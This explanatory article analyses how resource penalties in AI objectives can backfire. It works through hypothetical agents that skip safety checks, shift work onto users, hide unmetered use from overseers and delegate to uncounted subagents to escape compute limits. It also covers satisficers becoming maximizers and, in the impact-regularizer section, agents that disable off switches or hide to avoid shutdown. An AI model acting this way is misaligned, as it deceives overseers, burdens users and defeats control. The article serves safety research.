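# How objectives that minimize an agent's own resource use can backfire

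## What it means to charge an agent for its own resources

A resource penalty is a term in an agent's objective that lowers its score as its own measured use of compute, money, energy or time rises. To discourage waste, engineers include such terms when training robots and language models, and companies similarly pay managers bonuses for coming in under budget. But a penalty applies only to measured use, and an agent can often reduce that in ways that make other people use more resources.

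### Agents, rewards and the penalty weight

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings, acts on them and has a goal its actions can further. Examples include a warehouse robot, a program that repairs code and a purchasing department. An agent's objective is the rule that scores what happens.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns its behaviour from numerical scores called rewards. It tries an action, receives a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brought more reward in total. The program's policy is its current way of choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward expected over one complete run at the task. A consequence that the designer left out of the reward has no direct influence on what the program learns, even if the designer cares about it.

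Take a robot learning to leave a maze. If it earns one point for escaping and loses nothing for delay, a robot that wanders for a week does as well as one that walks straight out, and training gives it no reason to hurry. The textbook remedy is to take away a point for every time step spent inside. That is already a resource penalty, on time, and a sensible one. The general form is

score = task reward − λ × counted cost

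where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much task reward the agent gives up to save one unit of the penalized quantity. With λ = 0 cost makes no difference. With λ = 5 the agent will sacrifice up to five points of reward to save one unit. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use the same form for impact regularizers, which penalize how far an agent changes the world instead of how much it spends.

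The counted cost comes from a meter, such as a token counter, a timer or a line in a budget. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) Some meters combine several quantities. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026), which studies agents that work on code repositories, defines the cost of a run as a weighted sum of elapsed time, the tokens the agent reads and writes, its calls to tools such as search or edit, and the number of different files it loads in full. The weights put these quantities on a single scale, and choosing them requires judgement. Files get the largest default weight because loading an irrelevant file is the paper's standard example of waste. The paper also reports the four raw quantities, so that its conclusions do not depend on one set of weights. None of the four terms covers the hour a colleague spends reviewing the agent's edit,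 or the outage that follows if the edit passes its acceptance check and breaks something a month later.

Those items belong to a longer sum, the full cost to everyone:

full cost = counted cost + cost borne by others + expected loss from rare failures

The expected loss is the chance of a failure times the damage it does, so a 1% chance of losing 500 comes to 5. In their discussion of side effects, Lindner and colleagues give a reason why a designer can't simply add the missing terms to the objective. The designer can foresee most of what matters for the agent's particular job, but the list of everything else that might go wrong is endless, and anything left off it gets a reward of zero.

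### Why designers want such penalties

The most obvious reason to charge an agent for the resources it uses is to save money. The ride-hailing company Uber had spent its 2026 AI budget by April, according to *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026). It then sent smaller tasks to cheaper models, limited interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens (even on models that can handle a million) and showed engineers the running cost of each session. By late August, weekly requests to AI agents had grown 9.4 times since February, while total AI spending had held steady since April. On the same model, the cost of a thousand requests fell by nearly 34% from its April peak. These figures don't measure whether the code got worse, but they show how much a large user can save without using less AI. Uber's measures act on the people and systems around the agents, whereas a resource penalty builds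 the same pressure into the agent's own objective.

Speed matters for similar reasons. An agent that loads twenty files to change one line wastes the time of whoever is waiting for the answer.

Some writers on AI safety also hope that a frugal agent would seek less power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, more money and some protection against being switched off, so a capable agent would have a reason to seek all three. *Laziness in AI*, a forum post, points out that most people do not live this way and attributes this to laziness. It proposes penalizing an agent harshly for hard work. For example, an agent that kept its work under some threshold each hour might secure 50% of its possible score after one hour, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. One reply suggests charging the agent for the energy it uses. An AI that values smiling faces could say friendly words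 to everybody or wire everybody's facial muscles into a permanent smile, and since the wiring takes far more energy, a lazy AI may prefer the friendly words. The same reply suggests charging for the computation used in planning, in the hope that people could follow and react to simpler plans. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* similarly asks why anyone would build a superintelligence and then struggle to restrain it, when people control the computer it runs on.

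These are sketches, and a commenter objects in another reply on the thread that such an AI could do nothing particularly complex or clever. They belong to the wider idea of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping. The smiling-faces example also depends on the horrible plan happening to use more resources. Many harmful actions use few resources. Skipping a safety check, for example, uses fewer than doing it, so the same penalty would encourage an agent to skip it.

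### Four plans for one task

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database. The job is worth 100, λ is 1, and a botched move costs the company 500. The agent can choose among four plans.

Plan A uses 10 units, including a check of the result, and leaves a 1% chance of the loss. Plan B skips the check, uses 6 units and leaves a 5% chance. Plan C uses 5 units and leaves the check to the user, who uses 12 units on it, and the chance of the loss is again 1%. Plan D does the same work as Plan A, but the meter records only 2 of its 10 units.

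| Plan | Counted cost | Cost borne by others | Expected loss | Agent's score | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: does the work and checks it | 10 | 0 | 5 | 90 | 85 |
| B: skips the check | 6 | 0 | 25 | 94 | 69 |
| C: makes the user check | 5 | 12 | 5 | 95 | 78 |
| D: works off the meter | 2 | 8 | 5 | 98 | 85 |

The agent's score is 100 minus the counted cost alone. The full value is 100 minus all three costs. (Somebody still pays for the 8 unmetered units in Plan D, which is why they appear as a cost borne by others.)

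Plan A, the honest and careful one, comes last in the agent's ranking, and tuning λ alone does not fix this. The four plans score 100 − 10λ, 100 − 6λ, 100 − 5λ and 100 − 2λ, so Plan A is last whenever λ is above zero, and all four tie at zero. A small λ does narrow the gaps, which is useful if something else in the reward favours checking.

Plan B removes a safety margin, which is spare capacity, checking or maintenance that looks idle in normal times and prevents harm in rare ones. Dropping the check saves 4 units and adds 20 to the expected loss, yet 95 runs in 100 still end well, so someone who watches ten runs has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure. Not every check is worth the resources it uses. This one uses 4 units to lower the chance of failure by four percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a failure would lose more than 100 units. If the records had been worth 50, the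 agent would have been right to skip it.

Something like a mild form of Plan B appears in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), which trains a language model to divide a problem among tools and other agents. Its training includes an efficiency reward with a target for tool use. Cutting the target from 8 to 4 lowered accuracy by 3.14 points, which the paper attributes to the model using tools too sparingly and losing the benefit of cross-checking. Raising the target above 8 brought only modest gains, so most of the additional tool use was unnecessary. A routine test can detect a drop in accuracy, but the damage from Plan B might not be noticed until the records vanish.

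Plan C is an example of cost shifting, in which the agent lowers its own counted cost by raising someone else's. It saves the agent 5 units compared with Plan A but costs the user 12. Here too, the plan is worse only because the added cost exceeds the saving. If the user knew the records well and could check them for 3 units, Plan C would have a full value of 87 and would beat Plan A. The agent's score is 95 whether the user's check costs 3 units or 300, so the score can't be used to judge when the agent should hand over the work.

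Plan D is an example of hidden use. It uses no more than Plan A and does the job just as well, so in a single run nobody is worse off, but its record is false. An overseer who plans from that record will expect a hundred such jobs to take 200 units, when they will actually take 1,000. If the overseer also relies on the record to follow what the agent did, four-fifths of the work will be missing. This can happen without any intention to deceive. A program that learns by trial and error will drift towards unmetered work because it scored better that way.

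The numbers are invented and show only what the objective rewards. Whether a real agent finds such plans depends on what it can do. If an agent's only alternative to Plan A is a wasteful version that uses 15 units for the same result, the penalty would lead to a better outcome for the agent and for everyone else.

### A price or a limit

A resource penalty reduces an agent's reward for the resources it uses, but the agent can use any amount as long as the extra reward it gains makes up for the penalty. A cap, such as Uber's limit of 400,000 tokens per session, forbids use above a set amount and doesn't penalize use below it.

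Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that designers with a firm requirement should state it as a constraint, because a penalty weight sets a trade-off but not the level that results. A designer who wants to remove half of a network's parameters cannot work out the right weight from that requirement alone. In the paper's example, finding the weight took seven rounds of training, while a method that works directly with the limit needs one.

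Sometimes no penalty per unit of resource can reproduce the effect of a cap. In one example, an agent chooses x between 0 and π/2, where cos x is its error on a task and sin x is the amount of resources it uses. If resource use is capped at ε, the agent minimizes its error by choosing x = arcsin ε, which uses exactly the allowance. If the cap is replaced with a penalty of c per unit, the agent minimizes cos x + c sin x instead. It then uses the maximum for any c below 1 and nothing for any c above 1, because each unit of resource reduces the error more than the one before. When returns diminish steadily, the right penalty does reproduce the cap, but the designer still has to find it.

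Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits make accountability easier. Raising a limit is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but can be mistaken for routine tuning. They don't object to penalties on soft preferences, and a wish to save some money is often just a soft preference.

In the database example, a cap of 10 units with no price gives all four plans the same score of 100, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the bad ones. A cap of 6 rules out Plan A, the careful plan, and allows the other three. A cap therefore removes the incentive to choose a bad plan only if it is high enough to allow the careful one. It also relies on the same meter as a price does.

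*CARE-PO* (2026), a method for training agents to make fewer tool calls, combines a hard cap on calls with a graded charge below the cap. The charge depends on the number of calls divided by an estimate of how many the task needs. One more call raises that ratio by a third when the estimate is 3 and by a tenth when it is 10, so each extra call counts for less on harder tasks. Repeated calls add to the charge. The method's stated aim is that no run should trade correctness for efficiency, and an automatic grader decides whether the agent completed the task. This protects whatever the grader tests, but the grader and the call count can both miss a burden on the user or a failure that appears later.

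### Using few resources and acquiring few

An agent that uses resources sparingly won't necessarily seek less power, because using few resources is different from acquiring few. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists acquiring resources and using them efficiently as separate drives, meaning tendencies that a rational system would develop under almost any goal unless something counteracts them. Its example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot would seek more computing power, and money for books and tutors, and might break into computers or rob banks to get them. It would also seek a more efficient search algorithm, because the improvement takes a one-time effort and helps for as long as the robot runs.

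This argument is about idealized agents and includes no experiment, but the distinction between penalizing resource use and using resources efficiently does not depend on the bank robbery example. The chess robot has no resource penalty. It becomes efficient to win more games with whatever resources it can get, which means its efficiency is not evidence that its aims are modest.

A penalty on resource use applies only to what an agent spends, so an agent could gather ten thousand processors and incur no compute penalty while they sit idle. Conversely, an agent that runs a long calculation overnight on the single machine its owner provides uses a lot of compute but acquires nothing. A penalty on elapsed time even rewards acquisition, because spreading the work over more machines finishes it sooner. A penalty on spending money does discourage buying more machines, but not borrowing or stealing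 them.

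## Making thinking costly, and how delegation defeats it

A penalty on computation might limit how hard an agent searches for a plan, though it does not stop the agent from gathering processors. Some writers on AI safety think a long search is itself dangerous. An AI that looks at five ways to get paperclips will probably settle on buying them, while one that looks at trillions may find a bizarre plan that scores slightly higher. *Limited AGI*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, recommends "don't run the search" over running it and trying to make sure it returns the right answer. A compute penalty would give the agent itself a reason to avoid a long search.

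### The least powerful AI that can do the job

*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, which the forum user Houshalter posted in 2015, turns this into a specific objective. The AI must produce a plan for collecting 10,080 paperclips. A maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score, would look for the plan most likely to succeed. It might make itself thousands of times more intelligent than a human to find a plan with a 99.99% chance of success. Houshalter would instead score the AI on how little time it needs to reach a plan with a 90% chance. The AI stops once it has such a plan, because a better one earns nothing extra.

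The penalty applies only if the AI solves the problem, because otherwise doing nothing would incur the smallest penalty. The task also needs a pass-or-fail test, which rules out requests such as "as many paperclips as possible". Even a request for a fixed number needs the 90% threshold, because without it an AI could keep making spare paperclips and building sensors to recount them, to be more certain it had made enough.

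One commenter asked why the plan that takes the least computing to find should be safe. Houshalter replied that a less powerful intelligence could have found the same plan, and that nobody worries about weak intelligences taking over the world. This is a fair reason to expect fewer exotic plans, but the plans could still be careless, since leaving out a safety check saves thought as well as work. Houshalter concedes that the AI would still exploit any loophole in its task, and claims only to limit how much power it could use to do so.

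Houshalter also worries that the AI might submit, as its plan, a copy of its own source code with the resource limit removed. Writing such a plan could take very little thought, and the copy could then do all the searching that the original avoided. Houshalter answers that the plan would also have to include a way to get a computer and make the copy care about paperclips. A penalty on the plan's length would make the code hard to fit in, and an AI that cannot read its own code would have to reinvent AI using its own limited resources.

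Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) treats this as a general weakness of resource limits. An AI told to achieve something within a set number of computer cycles could use those cycles to build a subagent (a second agent that does work for the first) with the same goal and no limit on cycles. A commenter objected that humans, though powerful minds, have found it very hard to build subagents. One reply was that people would be much better at it if they could copy and edit their brains. Another was that a world with one AI in it has plenty of tools for making more.

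The objection is weaker for systems that already have helpers. The language model in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* routinely divides its problems among other agents, so it can delegate without reading its own code or inventing anything.

### When to stop looking

In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment examines the effect of penalizing an agent for thinking. An embedded agent's thinking happens inside the world it acts on, for example on a physical chip, so its objective can penalize that thinking. The agent then has to weigh the benefit of more deliberation against the penalty. Kinniment compares this to the trade-off animals face when they think, and cites experiments in which people traded mental effort against physical pain.

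The post's illustration is a slot machine where each payment buys a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1, and the player can stop at any point and cash in the best ticket. The tickets represent an agent's candidate plans. Each plan has a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the agent incurs a penalty of c for each plan it examines, and it can carry out only a plan it has examined.

Suppose the best plan so far is worth x. The next one beats it with probability 1 − x. When it does, its value lies on average halfway between x and 1, which is an improvement of (1 − x)/2. The average gain from one more draw is therefore

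(1 − x) × (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)²/2

and the agent should stop once this is smaller than c, which happens when

x > 1 − √(2c)

The agent only needs to look one draw ahead to decide whether to stop. It keeps the best plan it has found, so the gain from another draw can only shrink, and once a draw isn't worth making, no later draw will be.

With c = 0.02 the agent stops at 0.8. One plan in five is that good, so it examines five on average and pays 0.1 for them. The plan it accepts could be worth anything from 0.8 to 1, or 0.9 on average, which leaves a net value of 0.8. (In this model the expected net value always equals the stopping point.)

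From outside, the agent looks like a satisficer, which accepts any option above some threshold. It is still maximizing, but its objective includes a penalty for its own thinking. Kinniment suggests that its mildness might therefore be stable, since an agent already doing the best it can by its own objective has no reason to change how it chooses. That argument covers changes the agent makes to itself, but not help from outside.

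### What an uncounted helper is worth

Suppose the agent can hire a helper that searches on someone else's machines. The agent's meter does not record the helper's computation, and the helper can find a plan worth nearly 1. The agent expects a net value of 0.8 from searching alone. Hiring the helper gives it 1 minus the fee, so it gains from paying any fee under 0.2, which equals the penalty for ten of its own draws. Together they might examine a thousand plans, whereas the agent alone would have examined five. If the fee is under 0.1, the meter still shows a lower total than if the agent had searched alone.

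In general, the agent would pay a helper up to √(2c). A designer who raises the penalty on thinking to make the agent milder therefore also raises the amount the agent would pay to avoid that penalty. At c = 0.125, the agent working alone would settle for any plan worth more than 0.5, but it would pay a helper up to 0.5.

How much delegation matters depends on why the designer penalized computation. If the designer only wanted to save money, delegation just shifts the cost to someone else, and it may even be efficient if the helper's computers are cheap. But if the designer wanted to keep the system's search weak, delegation removes that protection even when the helper's computation is free.

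A commenter on Kinniment's post raised the same problem, noting that an agent that wants to think efficiently need not want its "children" to do so. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives as its standard example of mild optimization an AI that paints one car pink when asked and doesn't go on to fill galaxies with pink cars. It also describes a human version of the delegation problem, in which a sufficiently advanced human intelligence might get lazy and build an AI to do its work, because building it takes only limited effort. This would satisfy the lazy agent's preference for little work, even though the AI it built would work extremely hard.

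### Whether a flawed penalty protects itself

Kinniment doesn't expect anyone to write a compute penalty without loopholes, and gives delegation as an example. The post replies that an agent has to find a loophole before it can use it. On its first step the agent has not yet delegated anything, so the penalty applies to all of its thinking, and it takes the first plan that is good enough. If acceptable ordinary plans are common and loopholes are rare, it will probably settle on an ordinary plan before it finds a loophole.

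The stopping model can give a rough estimate of this. Suppose one plan in a thousand is an escape, and the agent values an escape at 1, the same as the best ordinary plan.

| Price per plan (c) | Agent stops at | Plans examined, on average | Most it would pay an uncounted helper | Chance that it picks an escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.02 | 4.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0% |
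| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.5% |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

As Kinniment argues, a higher price makes the agent less likely to stumble on an escape. But it also makes the escape more valuable to an agent that knows about it, so the price protects itself only while the agent doesn't know. The agent in the model draws plans blindly, whereas an agent that already knows it can call a helper simply compares 0.8 with 1 minus the fee and calls the helper. An agent can also learn the escape through trial-and-error training. In 10,000 training runs, a plan with a 0.5% chance would turn up about 50 times, and training would then make it more common because it scores higher.

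The risk of escape also accumulates over time, even for an ignorant agent. With a 1% chance of escape at each step, about 63% of agents (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) escape within 100 steps. Holding that figure to 5% would require a chance of about 0.05% per step. The agent searches lightly only because of the penalty, so after a complete escape it returns to full maximization at the next step. Kinniment concludes that the proposal needs a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps or some additional technique.

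The chance per step may not stay constant either. If an agent moves three-quarters of its computation to where the penalty doesn't apply, its effective penalty per plan falls from 0.02 to 0.005. It then searches longer, and its chance of picking a complete escape doubles. Kinniment warns that this feedback could produce sudden changes in behaviour when a designer adjusts the penalty, or when the agent changes its view of the available rewards.

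Self-protection is most plausible for an agent that does one short job and has no helper available. Kinniment does not really expect a simple version to keep real agents mild, but is weakly to moderately positive about further work in this direction. The post reports no experiment.

### Giving up, switching off and cutting corners

If c is above 0.5, the agent doesn't examine any plans, because a random plan is worth only 0.5 on average. Kinniment gives the example of an agent that must solve increasingly difficult puzzles and can go back to correct its answers. If the puzzles are easy and the penalty on computation is moderate, the agent solves nearly all of them, checks its answers until it is confident, and then stops computing. If the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, the best amount of computation is zero, and the agent gives up as soon as it realizes this.

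Once the penalty for further computation exceeds the benefit, the agent does best by using as little as possible, which might include switching itself off. Designers would welcome this in a machine that has finished its job. But as *The subagent problem is really hard* points out, an AI with a motive to shut itself down has no reason to give its subagents the same motive. An agent could delegate to a subagent, switch itself off and leave the subagent running.

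The stopping model penalizes only deliberation, meaning the search for a plan. Kinniment expects a real penalty to cover all computation, including what the agent uses to carry out the plan, because planning and execution are hard to separate. Engineers can already penalize neural networks for computation. In Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, for example, a network's own output sets the probability that it continues computing, and training penalizes the time it takes. But penalizing all of an agent's computation would affect which plan it prefers as well as how long it searches for one.

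Suppose one plan includes a check, is worth 0.95 and incurs a penalty of 0.20 for the computation needed to carry it out. Another skips the check, is worth 0.85 and incurs a penalty of 0.05. If the agent is penalized only for deliberation, it chooses the plan with the check. If it is penalized for all its computation, the plans score 0.75 and 0.80, and it skips the check. This would be sensible if the extra computation really used 0.15 worth of resources. But to discourage searching, a designer who wants a mild agent may set the penalty well above the value of the resources used, and the agent then cuts back on useful work as well.

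Kinniment suggests building systems in which carrying out a plan takes little computation, or about the same amount for every plan. This would help, though the penalty would still favour simple plans because they are easier to reason about.

### Satisficers and the maximizers they may build

Arbital explains why telling an agent to accept a good enough result, without a penalty on thinking, does not guarantee mildness. Suppose the agent scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing from a second pink car, but it still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it might use enormous resources for a little more certainty.

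A better rule, satisficing, accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. This permits a mild plan, but it also permits a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success, however extreme. It probably also permits a plan in which the agent replaces itself with a maximizer. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer would accept building another satisficer but may equally accept building a maximizer.

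Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a satisficer's easiest way to succeed may be to rewrite itself as a maximizer. If its own strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple, it can make that change and leave the strategy to the maximizer.

A commenter described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down for a second prize of 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which misses her target. As a maximizer she would wait for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it. She therefore has a reason to become a maximizer before the toss.

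Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to become a maximizer. One proposed writing the cutoff into the agent's goal, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded goal. The example therefore supports only the claim that a satisficer sometimes has a reason to become a maximizer and often has no reason not to, which is narrower than the title. This is still a problem for delegation, because an agent that is indifferent between a modest plan and an unlimited helper may choose the helper by chance, or because it considered that option first.

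### Choosing at random from the better plans

The quantilizer is an attempt by Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to build an agent that isn't indifferent in this way. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the designer starts with a distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%, keeping their relative weights.

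If an agent picks at random from the top 10% of actions, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times what the original distribution would cause, even if the designer never thought of that harm. For an agent that picks from the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. If a person would hand the job to a maximizer once in a million cases, this agent would do so at most once in 10,000. According to MIRI, building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize.

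The agent in the stopping model behaves like a quantilizer, although nobody designed it as one. At c = 0.02 it draws plans until one falls in the top 20%, which is equivalent to picking at random from the top 20%. This makes it at most five times as likely to choose an escape as a single random draw, so an escape that makes up 0.1% of plans has a 0.5% chance in the table. Unlike a quantilizer, which must still pick at random when it learns about a helper, this agent delegates to the helper because doing so raises its score.

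The guarantee depends on the original distribution. Suppose it comes from engineers who hand one job in fifty to an automated helper with no limit on its search. An agent that picks from the top 1% could then delegate every time without exceeding its bound, because delegation makes up 2% of the distribution. The bound also weakens when the agent makes many separate choices. If it picks from the top 10% twice, a harmful pair of actions can become 100 times as likely, and with three choices a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores. Arbital adds that a quantilizer would tend to miss a good long-term outcome that was very improbable to begin with.

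### Charging for the helper's thinking

The obvious fix is to count the helper's computation as the agent's own. In the stopping model, this works if the measurement includes all of it. A helper that examines 1,000 plans at a penalty of 0.02 each adds 20 to the agent's total penalty, and no plan is worth more than 1. The agent would then delegate only if the helper searched more efficiently than the agent does.

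Even an incomplete count of the helper's work reduces the gain from delegating. If the meter counts a quarter of that work, each plan the helper examines effectively carries a penalty of 0.005, and the best net value available through the helper is 0.9. The agent then gains 0.1 by delegating, compared with 0.2 when none of the helper's work is counted. A helper is no longer worth having if setting it up lowers net value by more than 0.1. However, the agent can choose among helpers, and it gains most from the one whose work the meter misses most. A meter that covers nine kinds of helper perfectly is little use if a tenth kind is available and uncounted.

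A penalty that covers every kind of helper would require a definition of "helper". *The subagent problem is really hard* asks whether the term includes a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it could be a slow computer. Kinniment describes the same difficulty in deciding what to exclude. The penalty should count thinking by the agent's delegates and successors, but not all future human thinking. An AI that gives a scientist a useful idea causes a lot of thought, and penalizing the AI for all of it would discourage it from being useful.

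Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) warns that an imperfect definition of "subagent" gives the AI a reason to build one that falls just outside the definition. Suppose the designers require that the AI's influence end if the AI stops. The AI could then build powerful subagents that undo their own effects if anything destroys the AI. These subagents would satisfy the rule and remain powerful for as long as the AI ran.

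In the same post, Armstrong tries to define subagents by how much information they process. An AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door permanently seals the others. The AI will be asleep when someone announces the right door, so it programs a robot to act for it. A robot that ignores the announcement succeeds 1% of the time and one that uses it always succeeds, so the success rate indicates how much the robot is thinking. Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot that has to bargain with the guard must process a lot of information, while one with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without processing much. A penalty on the robot's thinking would therefore favour using the bomb. Armstrong expects the definition to fail unless something is added to it.

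Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, would build the accounting into the agent's sense of identity. The agent would treat any "minions" it makes as part of its own body and make sure they are switched off along with it, and it would keep track of outside subcontractors and tell them to stop. This is easier to arrange than a definition that covers rocks and corporations, but it relies on the agent to keep the list of helpers, and a compute penalty rewards the agent for leaving them off. Arbital's stricter requirement is that the power of any optimizing process the agent creates, even as a side effect, should count against the agent, although building an equally mild helper could be acceptable.

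A commenter on Kinniment's post suggests penalizing the use of negentropy instead of computing time or energy, arguing that this would actually bound the system. Negentropy measures how far a physical system is from the run-down state in which it can do no more work. All computers and brains use it up, so a helper can't avoid the penalty by running on unusual hardware. Yet *Tackling the subagent problem* lists a cap on negentropy among the restrictions that subagents tend to evade. The objective must still specify whose use counts. Counting only the agent's own machine leaves out helpers running elsewhere, while counting everything penalizes the agent for processes unrelated to it, such as sunlight falling on the sea.

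Elapsed time is easier to attribute, because it passes no matter who does the work, but penalizing it rewards the agent for using many helpers at once. A designer who wanted to penalize the agent for only the negentropy it caused others to use would have to compare the world with one in which the agent had done nothing, which is the same comparison that impact regularizers rely on.

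## Penalizing effects compared with penalizing resource use

Impact regularizers measure an agent's effects from a baseline, usually the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Lindner and colleagues write their general form as

R = R_spec − λ · d(state, baseline)

where R_spec is the reward the designer specified and d measures the distance between the actual state and the baseline. A resource penalty has a meter reading in place of d. The meter records what the agent used, whereas d depends on what happened as a result, and the two can rank the same plans in opposite orders.

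### The short way through a vase

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a room. The direct route takes two steps but breaks a vase, and the way around takes five. With no penalty for steps, both routes earn 10 points. With a penalty of 1 point per step, the direct route earns 8 and the way around earns 5, so the robot has a reason to break the vase. The vase is a standard example, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses to separate the effects a task requires from those it doesn't.

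| Route | Steps | Score with a charge of 1 per step | Score with an added impact penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Around it | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the penalty is p per step and breaking the vase carries an impact penalty of I, the direct route scores 10 − 2p − I and the detour scores 10 − 5p. The robot takes the detour when I exceeds 3p, the penalty for the detour's three extra steps. If a designer later doubles the step penalty from 1 to 2 to make the robot finish faster, that threshold rises from 3 to 6, and an impact penalty of 4 no longer keeps the robot from breaking the vase.

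The impact penalty can also be too large. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to make an omelette, so the penalty for breaking eggs must be smaller than the reward for the dish. The detour is worth taking only if the owner values the vase at more than three steps, but with a flat penalty of 4, the robot would also walk around a cracked vase that the owner was about to throw away.

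Krakovna and colleagues tested a similar choice in a gridworld, a small simulated room made of squares. The agent received 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each move, and a box blocked the way. The shortest path pushed the box into a corner, where it could not be moved again, while a slightly longer path pushed it aside. The agent learned the short path when it had no impact penalty, and the longer one when the penalty used either relative reachability or attainable utility, the two measures explained below.

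A resource penalty works better than an impact penalty when a long computation changes little outside the agent. Suppose an agent can spend one hour of computing on a rough warehouse plan worth 60 points, or twenty hours on a better plan worth 75. With a resource penalty of 1 point per hour, the rough plan scores 59 and the better plan scores 55, so the agent picks the rough plan. An impact penalty is nearly the same for both, since each ends in a drawing on a screen, so the agent picks the better plan. If an hour of computing is really worth 1 point, the rough plan is the right choice, and using the impact penalty loses 4 points.

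*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this division explicit. Its scheme prices an action, such as a payment, email, database write or code deployment, if the action changes designated outside systems compared with doing nothing and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse it. It does not price internal reasoning or token generation. An agent moving customer records under this scheme would not lower its charge by skipping a check that only reads the records back, but it would also have no reason to stop repeating the check.

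### Measuring the change

One simple measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because it hits its maximum as soon as anything irreversible happens, so the agent pays the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. They propose relative reachability, the average loss of access across all N possible states:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(reach from baseline − reach from current state, 0)

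The sum runs over every state the world could be in. In the simplest version, reach is 1 if the agent can get to that state and 0 if it can't. Suppose the robot has ten places to stand and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 20 states. The robot can reach all 20 before the accident but only the 10 with a broken vase afterwards, so d = 10/20 = 0.5. With a weight of 8, the penalty is 4, as shown in the table.

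The measure rises with the damage, but by less each time when every state counts equally. In a room with a hundred vases, each breakage puts half of the remaining states out of reach. The first adds 0.5 to d and the tenth adds about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine vases is penalized very little for breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which could correct this.

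Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its real one. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i is the most reward the agent could still collect if it pursued that goal from now on. The penalty is

λ × Σ |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)| / Σ Q_i(doing nothing)

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, displaying the vase, sweeping the floor and reaching the kitchen, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase lowers the value of displaying it to 0 and, because of the shards, the value of sweeping to 8. The total change is 12 out of 30, so the penalty is 0.4λ. Fitting a faster motor might raise sweeping to 14 and reaching the kitchen to 13, which would also incur a penalty of 7λ/30, or about 0.23λ. The designer doesn't have to guess which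 goals matter. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable because it might otherwise avoid shutdown. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off could hide in the factory, which would leave it better able to pursue every goal than if it had done nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch under one choice of baseline, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. However, penalizing all change also discourages useful change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still penalizes only negative effects.

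The abilities in these formulas are the agent's. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. If an agent leaves a tedious check to its user, the user loses an afternoon and the agent's options stay the same. Unless the objective also includes other people's welfare, the agent can therefore shift work onto them as easily under this kind of impact penalty as under a penalty on tokens.

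### Baselines and offsetting

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, the most obvious choice, penalizes the agent for changes that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a dish moves on a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. An agent with no impact penalty mostly left the dish alone and scored 0.8 out of 1. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, and scored 0.

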